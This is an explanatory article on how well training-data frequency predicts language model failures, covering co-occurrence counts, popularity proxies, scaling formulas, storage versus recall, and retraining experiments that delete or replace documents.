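# How well training-data frequency predicts language model failures

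## What a frequency explanation claims and how to test it

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and calculates a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and calculates again. Developers train the model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, they run it over a very large body of text, the corpus. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable. In post-training, they use example answers, ratings or automatic rewards to shape how the model answers and acts.

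Most of the information about the world that a model can output comes from its training corpus, so a common diagnosis for a wrong answer is that the corpus contained too little relevant text. This is a frequency explanation, meaning a claim that a model fails, or behaves in some way, because of how often something appeared in its training data. How informative the claim is depends on what that "something" is.

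### Five counts for one wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model "In what city was Dante born?" and it answers "Rome" instead of "Florence". The question is adapted from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). At least five quantities could explain the error.

| What one counts | Explanation of the error | Where else the model should fail |
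|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Dante | The model met too little text about Dante | Most questions about Dante, on any subject |
| Mentions of Florence | The model seldom met the city | Questions about Florence, and questions whose answer is Florence |
| Documents that name both (the co-occurrence count) | The corpus seldom put the person and the city together | This fact, though perhaps no other fact about Dante or Florence |
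| Output probability of "Florence" | "Florence" is a less likely piece of text than "Rome", before anyone considers the question | Questions whose answer is an unlikely string |
| Questions of this type (the task frequency) | The corpus seldom asks for birthplaces | Birthplace questions about anybody |

The right-hand column shows how to tell the explanations apart. If the model also misplaces Napoleon and Chaucer, a shortage of text about Dante cannot fully explain the error. If it correctly answers who wrote the *Divine Comedy* and where Machiavelli came from, the gap is more likely to be the link between Dante and Florence. Test design can also rule out an explanation. PopQA, a set of factual questions from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), uses one fixed template for every birthplace question. Task frequency is therefore the same for all of them,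 so it cannot explain why a model gets one poet's birthplace right and another's wrong.

The counts tend to rise together, since famous people and famous cities share many documents. One count can therefore seem to predict accuracy only because it is correlated with another. Kandpal and colleagues found that the count of either name alone no longer tracked accuracy when a question's two names shared fewer than five documents.

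Even "mentions of Dante" is ambiguous, because it could mean mentions of the man under any name or only appearances of the exact name in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, separated the two by asking for the same fact under different names, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". In a preliminary check on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, changing only the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. Accuracy rose with both counts. After the researchers allowed for the overlap between the counts, the correlation was 0.14 for the person and 0.07 for the exact name, where 1 is a perfect relationship, so each count adds a little information that the other lacks.

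A document count can include pages that don't state the fact in question. For example, a page can name Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted only documents in which a language model had verified that the answer was present, and found that a small model's accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with 1 to 5. A count can also miss relevant pages, because text that does not match a question can still hold enough information to answer it, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) cautions. A search for "Florence", for example, would miss a page that only calls Dante a Florentine poet.

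### Why researchers compare counts on a log scale

Word counts in ordinary text are extremely uneven. According to Zipf's law, the *n*th most common word appears roughly 1/*n* times as often as the most common one, so the second appears about half as often and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* explains that frequency plotted against rank forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with a steeper drop among very rare words.

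Names of people, places and things are similarly uneven in frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, an open corpus of 11 terabytes, for the named entities in a large knowledge base. About two-thirds appeared fewer than 1,000 times and about 5% more than 100,000 times. In *LMEnt* (2025), an annotated corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, 993,000 entities have exactly one hyperlink and only 13,000 have more than 1,000. Even countries range from 441 million mentions for China to 6.8 million for Luxembourg in the corpus that *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined.

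On an ordinary scale, nearly all of these entities would sit close to zero, and the few with very high counts would determine the slope of any fitted line. A log scale measures ratios instead, so the step from 10 mentions to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to a million. This assumes that multiplying the mentions by ten helps learning about equally wherever the count starts. A log scale also can't include zero, which has no logarithm. Nishida and colleagues dropped every case with a count of zero, partly because a zero may only mean that the software failed to recognise a name, and kept 4,284 of their 30,560 cases for the analysis of one corpus. This precaution is sensible, but it removes some of the rarest facts, where a frequency explanation ought to work best.

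### Popularity proxies

All this requires a searchable corpus. Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so researchers use popularity as a proxy for frequency. The usual measure is Wikipedia page views, which Mallen and colleagues used for PopQA. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, combines page views with the length of an entity's page, its links, its identifiers in outside databases and the number of facts on record about it.

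How well a proxy tracks training-data frequency depends on which entities are compared. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared page views with actual counts in a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.76. But the sample held only the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent entities of each type, so a proxy could score well just by separating famous entities from obscure ones. The correlation was 0.41 within the frequent group and 0.10 within the rare group.

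Other checks of popularity as a proxy for corpus frequency give widely varying results. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity and corpus counts for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports an ordinary correlation of only 0.34 between page views and how often names appear in Wikipedia's text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models give to a name. This last figure is weaker support for the proxy than it looks, because it compares page views with model behaviour rather than with corpus counts.

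A proxy for training-data frequency, such as page views, can separate Dante from a minor provincial poet but probably cannot rank two minor poets. If a study finds no frequency effect among rare entities, the reason may only be that page views are a poor measure of how often those entities appear in the training data.

### Three claims of rising strength

With a count in hand, one can claim three quite different things about it. The weakest claim is that the count correlates with accuracy. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a clear instance. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how many were real and relevant, using the number of published works on a topic as their proxy. Their measure of success was variance explained, or R², the share of the differences between cases that a predictor accounts for. Model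 size accounted for 42% of it. Topic frequency added 18%, and about 40% was left over. (Smith co-founded the service that graded the references; in a check run by the other authors, it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings.)

Smith and colleagues say that this is correlational. Topics with a large literature may differ from topics with a small one in other ways. For example, they may have a few classic works that everyone cites.

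A stronger claim is that changing the count changes the behaviour. This makes frequency a cause, though not necessarily the only cause or a large one. To test the claim, researchers must either add or remove text, retrain the model and measure the difference, or estimate that difference with influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving a training example more or less weight.

The strongest claim is that the counts are the whole cause. If so, every model trained on that corpus should do equally well on two facts with equal counts. The unexplained 40% does not refute this on its own, since a crude proxy would leave some differences unexplained even if true frequency explained everything. The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with this claim, as are the gaps of up to 0.23, on a quality scale with a maximum of 1, that Smith and colleagues found between models of the same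 size with different training. One such pair was a model and a later fine-tuned version of it.

Those results point to the main rivals of a frequency explanation:

- Model capacity: a small model may lack room for a fact that a larger one stores from the same text.
- Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens: it can hide the letters of a word from a model that has met the word millions of times.
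- Computation: some problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, can need more steps than a model carries out before it answers.
- Post-training rewards: they can teach a model to guess confidently, or to agree with the user, where pretraining had left it with sound knowledge.

### Where counts are nearly the whole story

Even the strongest claim is nearly true during one period of training. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models of different designs and recorded, at about 200 points in training, how well each predicted 611 common words. They measured surprisal, −log₂ *P*(*w*), where *P*(*w*) is the probability the model gave to the word *w* that came next. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and lower surprisal means better prediction.

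All four models began with random guesses and then moved towards single-word frequencies, where each word's probability is its share of the corpus, whatever the context. This made some predictions worse at first. "Lollipop", for example, is so rare that its frequency is a worse prediction than a random guess, so the models' predictions for it got worse before they improved. The models then approached word-pair frequencies, where a word's probability depends on the word before it, and later moved away from those too. The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91 to 94% of the variance in when the models learned it, compared with 1% for children learning to talk.

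Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, sampled text from five training runs of a small model. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens it produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of its completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 it was mostly writing coherent sentences. A model at the 100-step stage would get Dante's birthplace wrong purely because of token frequency, since it would output "the" after any prompt.

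Single-word counts then become less predictive. In the same runs, a token's frequency explained 76% of the variance in when the model learned to predict it, but only 27% of the variance in how well the model predicted it by the end. Adding the token's probability given the four tokens before it raised the second figure by about 32 percentage points, so a more specific kind of count explained a good part of the rest.

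Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, confirmed the sequence on 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context together explained 86 to 98% of the variance in word probabilities at the peak of the frequency stage. Later in training they explained less, but always at least half, and larger models moved further from raw frequency than smaller ones. These figures are for the probabilities of words in ordinary sentences, where much is routine, so they do not show that half of a mature model's factual errors come from frequency.

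### Naming the count in advance

For a mature model, then, someone has to say which count matters before seeing the error. Suppose for simplicity that the five counts for Dante are independent, and that a count is "low" if it falls in the bottom fifth for its kind. The chance that at least one of them is low is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Anyone who waits for an error and then looks for a low count will therefore find one about two times out of three, even if frequency has nothing to do with errors. Real counts overlap, which lowers the figure, but alternative names, corpora and proxies raise it again. Even if every count is high, one can still say that "Rome" was too common. An explanation this flexible fits any error. It would have fitted the right answer nearly as well, but people don't check this because they don't ask for explanations of right answers.

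A prediction made in advance can't be adjusted to fit the results. It specifies the count, the corpus or proxy, and how steeply accuracy should rise with the count. It covers a whole set of questions, including those the model gets right, and excludes the ones that suggested the idea. The test should hold model size and question type fixed, or at least measure them.

A frequency explanation must also say what counts as a failure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three bands of popularity and tested what models could state about them. For GPT-5.4, recall (the share of known facts that the model produced) rose from 0.34 in the lowest band to 0.47 in the highest, while precision (the share of its statements that were true) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could report either that popularity improved the model's performance or that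 it worsened it.

The most informative cases are those where frequency predicts a wrong answer. For example, Chan and colleagues asked models whether France or Brazil is larger. The corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, but Brazil is about fifteen times the size.

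## How well frequency predicts factual recall

Researchers have tested frequency explanations most thoroughly on short factual questions, where they can count the documents that pair a question's subject with its answer. In the founding study, Kandpal and colleagues counted these documents in five corpora for each question they took from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a dataset drawn from a web search log.

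### Counting documents for each question

To count relevant documents, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that labels each person, place or thing in a text with a fixed identifier, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same man. Labelling 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question, the researchers picked the most common entity among the accepted answers, and then the entity in the question that appeared with it in the most documents. Any document that mentioned both counted as relevant.

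To check the matches, they read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant, so the matching was about 60% precise. A question with ten "relevant" documents may therefore have only three or four that contain the answer. If that share were the same for every question, the curve of accuracy against log count would only shift sideways. In practice the share must vary, and random errors in a count usually make its link to accuracy look weaker than it is.

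Even so, accuracy was strongly linked to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a 560-million-parameter model from the same family.

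Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions with few relevant training documents are simply harder. They used Natural Questions, for which five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and compared one person's answer with those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and models given the right paragraph showed roughly the same trend, so these questions are not unusually confusing. But neither the people nor these models had to remember anything, so rare facts could still be harder to memorise than common ones. The team's retraining test, in which accuracy fell after they deleted relevant documents, is better evidence of a causal effect.

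The counts also agreed closely between corpora, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across the TriviaQA questions. Researchers can therefore use counts from a public corpus in place of counts from a similar private one. The drawback for developers is that another general collection of web text would mostly add documents about subjects already common in the training data.

### Which count predicts best

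Mallen and colleagues found a similar result at about the same time using PopQA and page views. PopQA has since become a standard test, and most of its questions are about obscure facts. *LMEnt* reports that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, answered 13.9% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 74% of those whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia.

*LMEnt* trained models on Wikipedia alone, so it could compare page views with exact counts of mentions in the training data. Of the five predictors it tested, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy best. Page views and mention counts for the subject or the answer alone did worse.

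Co-occurrence also predicts how a model represents a fact internally. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) studied 25 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model takes its internal representation of the subject, Miles Davis, which is a list of numbers, and transforms it through many layers of computation into the output "trumpet". For some relations, one simple formula, *W***s** + *b*, approximates this whole process for nearly every subject, where **s** is the subject's representation, *W* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The researchers scored each formula by how often they could use it to change the model's output, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

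That score correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count for the relation, compared with 0.66 for subject counts and 0.59 for object counts. The formula worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. How early in training a relation reached the threshold made no difference. These figures are averages over whole relations, so they do not show whether a model knows which instrument a particular musician plays.

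### Why a steep curve can fail on a single question

The same problem affects the curve for BLOOM-176B. Suppose the model correctly answers 25 of 100 rare questions and 55 of 100 common ones. The best prediction from document counts alone is "wrong" for every rare question and "right" for every common one. That prediction is correct for 75 rare questions and 55 common ones, or 65% of the total. Predicting "wrong" every time is correct for 75 rare questions and 45 common ones, or 60%, so knowing the counts improves the predictions by only five percentage points.

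Frequency also explains only a modest share of the variance between questions, about 9%. The overall accuracy is 40%, so the variance of single outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's accuracy differs from the average by 0.15, so the variance between groups is 0.15² = 0.0225, and 0.0225 / 0.24 ≈ 0.09. A graph of the two group averages would not show this, because averaging removes the variation within each group.

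The numbers also limit how many errors rarity can explain. The model got 75 of the 100 rare questions wrong. If those questions had had a thousand times as many documents, matching the common ones, it would still have got about 45 wrong. Assuming that the whole difference is causal and that extra documents never hurt, rarity explains 30 of the 75 errors, or 40%.

The curve is still important. A developer can rely on group averages to learn which subjects a model handles badly, but they don't explain why it got a particular fact wrong, such as Dante's birthplace.

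### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Smith and colleagues turned the two main influences on recall, model size and frequency, into a formula for the quality of the scholarly references that a model lists. Their full set covers 38 models and about 8,900 references, and in 37 of the models scores tended to be higher on topics with a larger literature. The formula itself comes from 16 of the models and 3,661 references:

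quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters. With these constants, it must be in billions, because the raw count would give every model a score of almost exactly 1. *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

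For a model with 405 billion parameters, log₁₀ *P* is 2.61, which contributes 3.86. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, so log₁₀ *S* is 6.08, which contributes 2.80. The sum is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the predicted score is σ(1.47), or about 0.81. "School dropout prevention in rural areas" has only 32 works, so it contributes 0.69, the sum is −0.64 and the predicted score is 0.35. The same calculation for smaller models gives the following.

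| Parameters | Predicted score, 1.2 million works | Predicted score, 32 works | Works needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | about 240 million |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | about 220,000 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | about 780 |

The largest topic in the study, energy, has 8.6 million works, so the formula implies that a typical 8-billion-parameter model would not reach a score of 0.5 on any topic. It also implies that multiplying a model's parameters by ten raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,650.

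Topic frequency added 18 percentage points to the variance explained and model size added 42, but the comparison favors size because the models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Frequency explains about 31% of the variance that size leaves unexplained, a figure more relevant to someone using a single model. This is well above the 9% in the example with 200 questions, partly because each score here is an average over up to ten references, and averages are easier to predict than single answers.

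### The signal-to-noise account

Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the formula by treating recall as the detection of a signal in noise. A model represents each concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. It learns more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. When the model retrieves one concept, the overlaps add noise from the others.

Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Larger models have more dimensions, so they have less interference. More text about a concept strengthens its signal, and the model recalls the concept when the signal exceeds the interference. On this account, models lose rare concepts first as they get smaller.

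A plausible reason for the weak signal is that a fact's expected contribution to training updates is proportional to its share of the corpus, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Later updates from more common text can then overwrite what little the model has learned about a rare fact.

The account predicts that if a larger model has less interference, the real papers it recalls should include less famous ones. Smith and colleagues found that the median paper Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years of publication.

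This supports the general idea more than the exact formula. Smith and colleagues chose σ because it is a convenient curve that stays between 0 and 1, and they accept that other curves might fit equally well.

They also measure frequency only indirectly, by counting the works on a topic rather than how often each work appeared in training. A large literature may mean that training repeated the same classic papers many times, or that there were more papers to learn. It also makes the task easier. A model that needs ten references on climate change can choose the ten most famous of 1.2 million works, whereas one that needs ten on rural school dropout must name almost a third of the works OpenAlex lists on that topic, or cite papers on nearby subjects. Scores could therefore be lower on small topics even if training had repeated every paper equally often.

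The formula also cannot account for differences between models of the same size, which can exceed the 0.23 that Smith and colleagues report. Among models with 8 billion parameters, they scored Llama 3.1 at 0.32 and Qwen3 at 0.05, a gap of 0.27. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 and 0.45. Differences in training data or method can evidently matter as much as a large change in topic frequency.

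### Where the pattern weakens

Several results from newer models do not fit a simple rule that accuracy rises with frequency. *Beyond Questions* found that GPT-5.4 stated more of the known facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements about them were true (lower precision). Of the other two models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, with precision going from 0.37 to 0.48, while Llama 4 Scout hardly changed.

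GPT-5.4's result is probably due in part to the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for obscure ones. A model that has to list more facts will run out of ones it is sure of. In a separate experiment that varied the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% with the smallest numbers to between 52% and 55% with the larger ones. Precision also depends on how readily a model guesses, so lower precision on popular subjects doesn't necessarily mean the model knows them less well.

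Models were also less accurate about rare entities in a test that held the amount of text roughly constant. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5's answers averaged 25 to 30 separate claims for both popular and rare entities. An automatic checker found support in the entity's Wikipedia page for 74 to 88% of GPT-5's claims about popular entities and 50 to 63% of those about rare ones. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 40 to 57% of their precision (the share of claims supported) on the rare entities.

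The measured size of the effect depends on how answers are checked. When Braslavski and colleagues let the checker use other Wikipedia pages as well, GPT-5's gap between popular and rare entities shrank from 14–25 percentage points to 8–14, mainly because its scores on popular entities fell. In a simpler check, they compared the river lengths in the answers with a database. The small Llama model's lengths were off by an average of 7% for the most popular rivers and 63% for the rarest. GPT-5's were off by 10% and 17%, and by only 4% for rivers of middling popularity.

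*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) found that an entity's popularity made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3. Its questions, such as why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to attend a football match in London, combine a fact with everyday reasoning. The questions about common and rare entities use the same general rules, so the reasoning is equally difficult in both halves. o3 gave a correct explanation for 68.5% of the questions about common entities and 67.9% of those about rare ones. The other four models scored between 0.7 and 4.2 percentage points lower on rare entities than on common ones.

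This result shows how little frequency may matter to a score when a model can reason its way to an answer. It doesn't show that o3 remembers rare people as well as famous ones, because Toroghi and colleagues accepted any one of several explanations, and some need little specific knowledge. For example, a model could guess from Barley's career that she is a German citizen. Even the explanations they marked as correct often contained false claims, and they contained more false claims when the entity was rare.

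*LMEnt* found that a model forgot some facts even when they appeared often in training. The researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and recorded which PopQA facts it had learned or forgotten. It learned about 8% of facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times in an interval, and it forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of this forgetting is expected, since a model can only forget what it has learned, and it learns frequent facts more often. The overall gain still rose with frequency.

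The way the text names an entity may partly explain why models fail to recall some frequent facts. Among the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model got right were more likely to come from passages that named both subject and answer explicitly, for example with "Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president". A count that treats all these passages as equal misses this difference, though nobody has yet tested whether it affects recall by rewriting the passages and training again.

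### The forecast for rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rarely mentioned facts as accurately as people who had the text in front of them. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line to human accuracy. In their introduction, they give a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) as an example of the size required, but their detailed analysis puts it at over a quintillion (10¹⁸).

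These are 5,700 and 5.7 million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The largest BLOOM model is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so the forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes that models will keep answering directly from memory.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions in seven bands of obscurity. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that better methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts, such as the year a student contest began, which a model has to store.

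Li's method makes the fit look better than it would on a random set of questions, because Li removed any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This removes ambiguous questions, but also some evidence against the trend. The result for the hardest band is still informative, because even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

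The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Their formula predicts 0.91 and 0.56, which is close for the common topic but too high for the rare one. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on school dropout, although the rounded constants in their formula give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the other forecast of a quadrillion, mostly because the two forecasts use different questions, curves and targets.

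The assumption that models answer directly from memory has held up less well than the line relating frequency to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses were correct on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject), and required more than half of the responses to each question to be correct.

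GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. Rarity lowered the share of facts stored by only a few percentage points in the strongest models, but the gap in recall between popular and rare facts often exceeded 25 points. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

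The definitions exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact but all four to count as recalling it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each test for popular facts and an 85% chance for rare ones, and that the tests are independent. It would appear to store 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, a gap of two points, but to recall 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. Real tests of the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is smaller. The benefit of thinking is also hard to explain unless many of the missing answers were available to the model in some form.

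Neither study repeats Kandpal and colleagues' test on the same questions, but together they suggest that the forecast was wrong about facts that appear on Wikipedia. The strongest models have usually stored these facts and can often recover them by thinking, with far fewer than a quadrillion parameters. More parameters still help a model store obscure facts, but the open models that Li tested can't recall the most obscure ones, such as the work of a little-cited researcher.

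Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had failed to store only 2 to 5% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but could not directly recall at least a quarter of them. So when either model answers without thinking and gets one of these facts wrong, the chance that it never stored the fact is at most about one in five.

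## What happens when the training data are changed

A model can do better on the subjects that a corpus mentions most, even if it never trained on those mentions. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) deleted every sentence from a Persian corpus that named any of 437 people, places, products and other subjects. They then continued training an English model on the remaining text and tested it in Persian on facts it knew in English. The model did better on subjects that had appeared in more of the deleted sentences, probably because subjects famous in Persian are often famous in English too, and the model had learned about them from English text.

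Any correlation between counts and accuracy, including the curve for BLOOM-176B, could arise in a similar way. To find out whether the counted text affects accuracy, researchers have to change that text and retrain the model.

### How a retraining experiment works

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method in which researchers pick test questions on which a model shows some behaviour, find the training documents that might have caused it, alter those documents and repeat the training from the same starting point. For example, they could take a model that correctly names Dante's birthplace, replace the documents that mention both Dante and Florence with documents about other things, and see whether the retrained model still answers "Florence".

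A control group of questions that the researcher did not target shows whether the change damaged the model in general. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they trained on the same data in the same order, which they attribute to how training divides work among many processors.

### Deleting 30% of a corpus

Kandpal and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment to check their counting study. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents they had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the remaining text.

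Kandpal and colleagues found that the second model was significantly less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, the two models hardly differed, because the first model seldom answered them correctly. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about common facts than about rare ones.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To allow for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. But a weaker model would lose accuracy on those questions too, and it would lose the most on common questions, where the first model had the most correct answers to lose. Testing questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much of the drop came from the second model being weaker overall.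 That slight weakness probably can't explain a significant drop, so frequency is very likely a cause, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided most of these problems by changing much less text. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish the training documents in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. They reran 500 steps of training for the 1-billion-parameter version and 150 steps for the 7-billion-parameter version, at two early points for each.

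The test facts came from ParaRel, a set of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". To reduce the risk of including lucky guesses, the team targeted facts that the model first got right at the end of the chosen stretch and kept getting right for thousands of steps afterwards. They then replaced each document that named both the subject and the answer with an unrelated document, nearly always of the same length, so the retrained model went through as many steps as the original.

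The replacements affected only 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents, yet accuracy fell on the targeted facts and hardly changed on all others. It made little difference whether the replacements were unrelated or expressed the same relation between other entities, such as a different country and its capital. The drop therefore came from removing text about those particular pairs rather than from having fewer examples of capitals in general, so task frequency can't explain it.

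The models still learned many of the targeted facts. Their accuracy on these facts was 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation, depending on the model and the stretch of training. If the models had learned these facts only from co-occurrences in that stretch, accuracy would have fallen to the baseline.

The remaining accuracy may come partly from earlier training. The model got every targeted fact wrong at the start of the stretch, but it may have been close to getting some of them right. To see how far accuracy could fall, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer. This stopped learning completely in both models at both points, so earlier training was not enough by itself. Documents that mention only Dante or only Florence seem to help the model learn the connection between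 them.

That last result is less precise than the others, because it required replacing 17.3 to 43.7% of the documents. This removed much of the text containing the names, so the model may have become less familiar with the names themselves, as well as losing evidence for the facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme intervention, replacing all names in the corpus with placeholders before training so that the model can't associate facts with names.

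Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to speed up learning. For facts that the model would normally learn in the next stretch of training, they moved the documents that named both subject and answer into the current stretch. Accuracy on those facts rose well above its original level, though not to 100%.

All these changes came very early in training. That was a sensible time to test, because most of the facts that met the team's definition of "learned" were learned by step 4,000. But the experiments don't show how much of the effect would last to the end of a full training run.

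### Pronouns and harder questions

The same method works for behaviour other than factual recall. Nadkarni and colleagues tested gender bias by asking the model which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They chose sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job and wrong when it did not. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in training documents that mentioned those jobs, and trained again.

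The bias shrank in both models, for jobs stereotyped as male and for jobs stereotyped as female. The swaps altered at most 0.7% of the tokens and didn't change how often each job was mentioned, so they isolate the effect of co-occurrence better than deleting whole documents does. But the evidence is limited, because each test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

Many exam questions, such as "What do herpetologists study?" (reptiles and amphibians), contain no pair of names to count. Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents for three sets of multiple-choice questions. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, while DPR compares numerical representations of their meaning. The researchers replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question.

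On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model answered 89.8% of the targeted questions correctly after retraining on the original text. Its accuracy fell to 48.3% when the team removed the BM25 matches and to 59.4% when they removed the DPR matches, compared with a baseline of 25%. Across all three sets and both models, removing BM25 matches lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 percentage points and removing DPR matches lowered it by 4 to 30, but accuracy always stayed well above the baseline.

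Exploratory tests suggested that replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 changed the results very little. The missing evidence was therefore probably not in documents ranked slightly below the search cutoff. It may have been in earlier training text, or in documents that neither method ranks highly.

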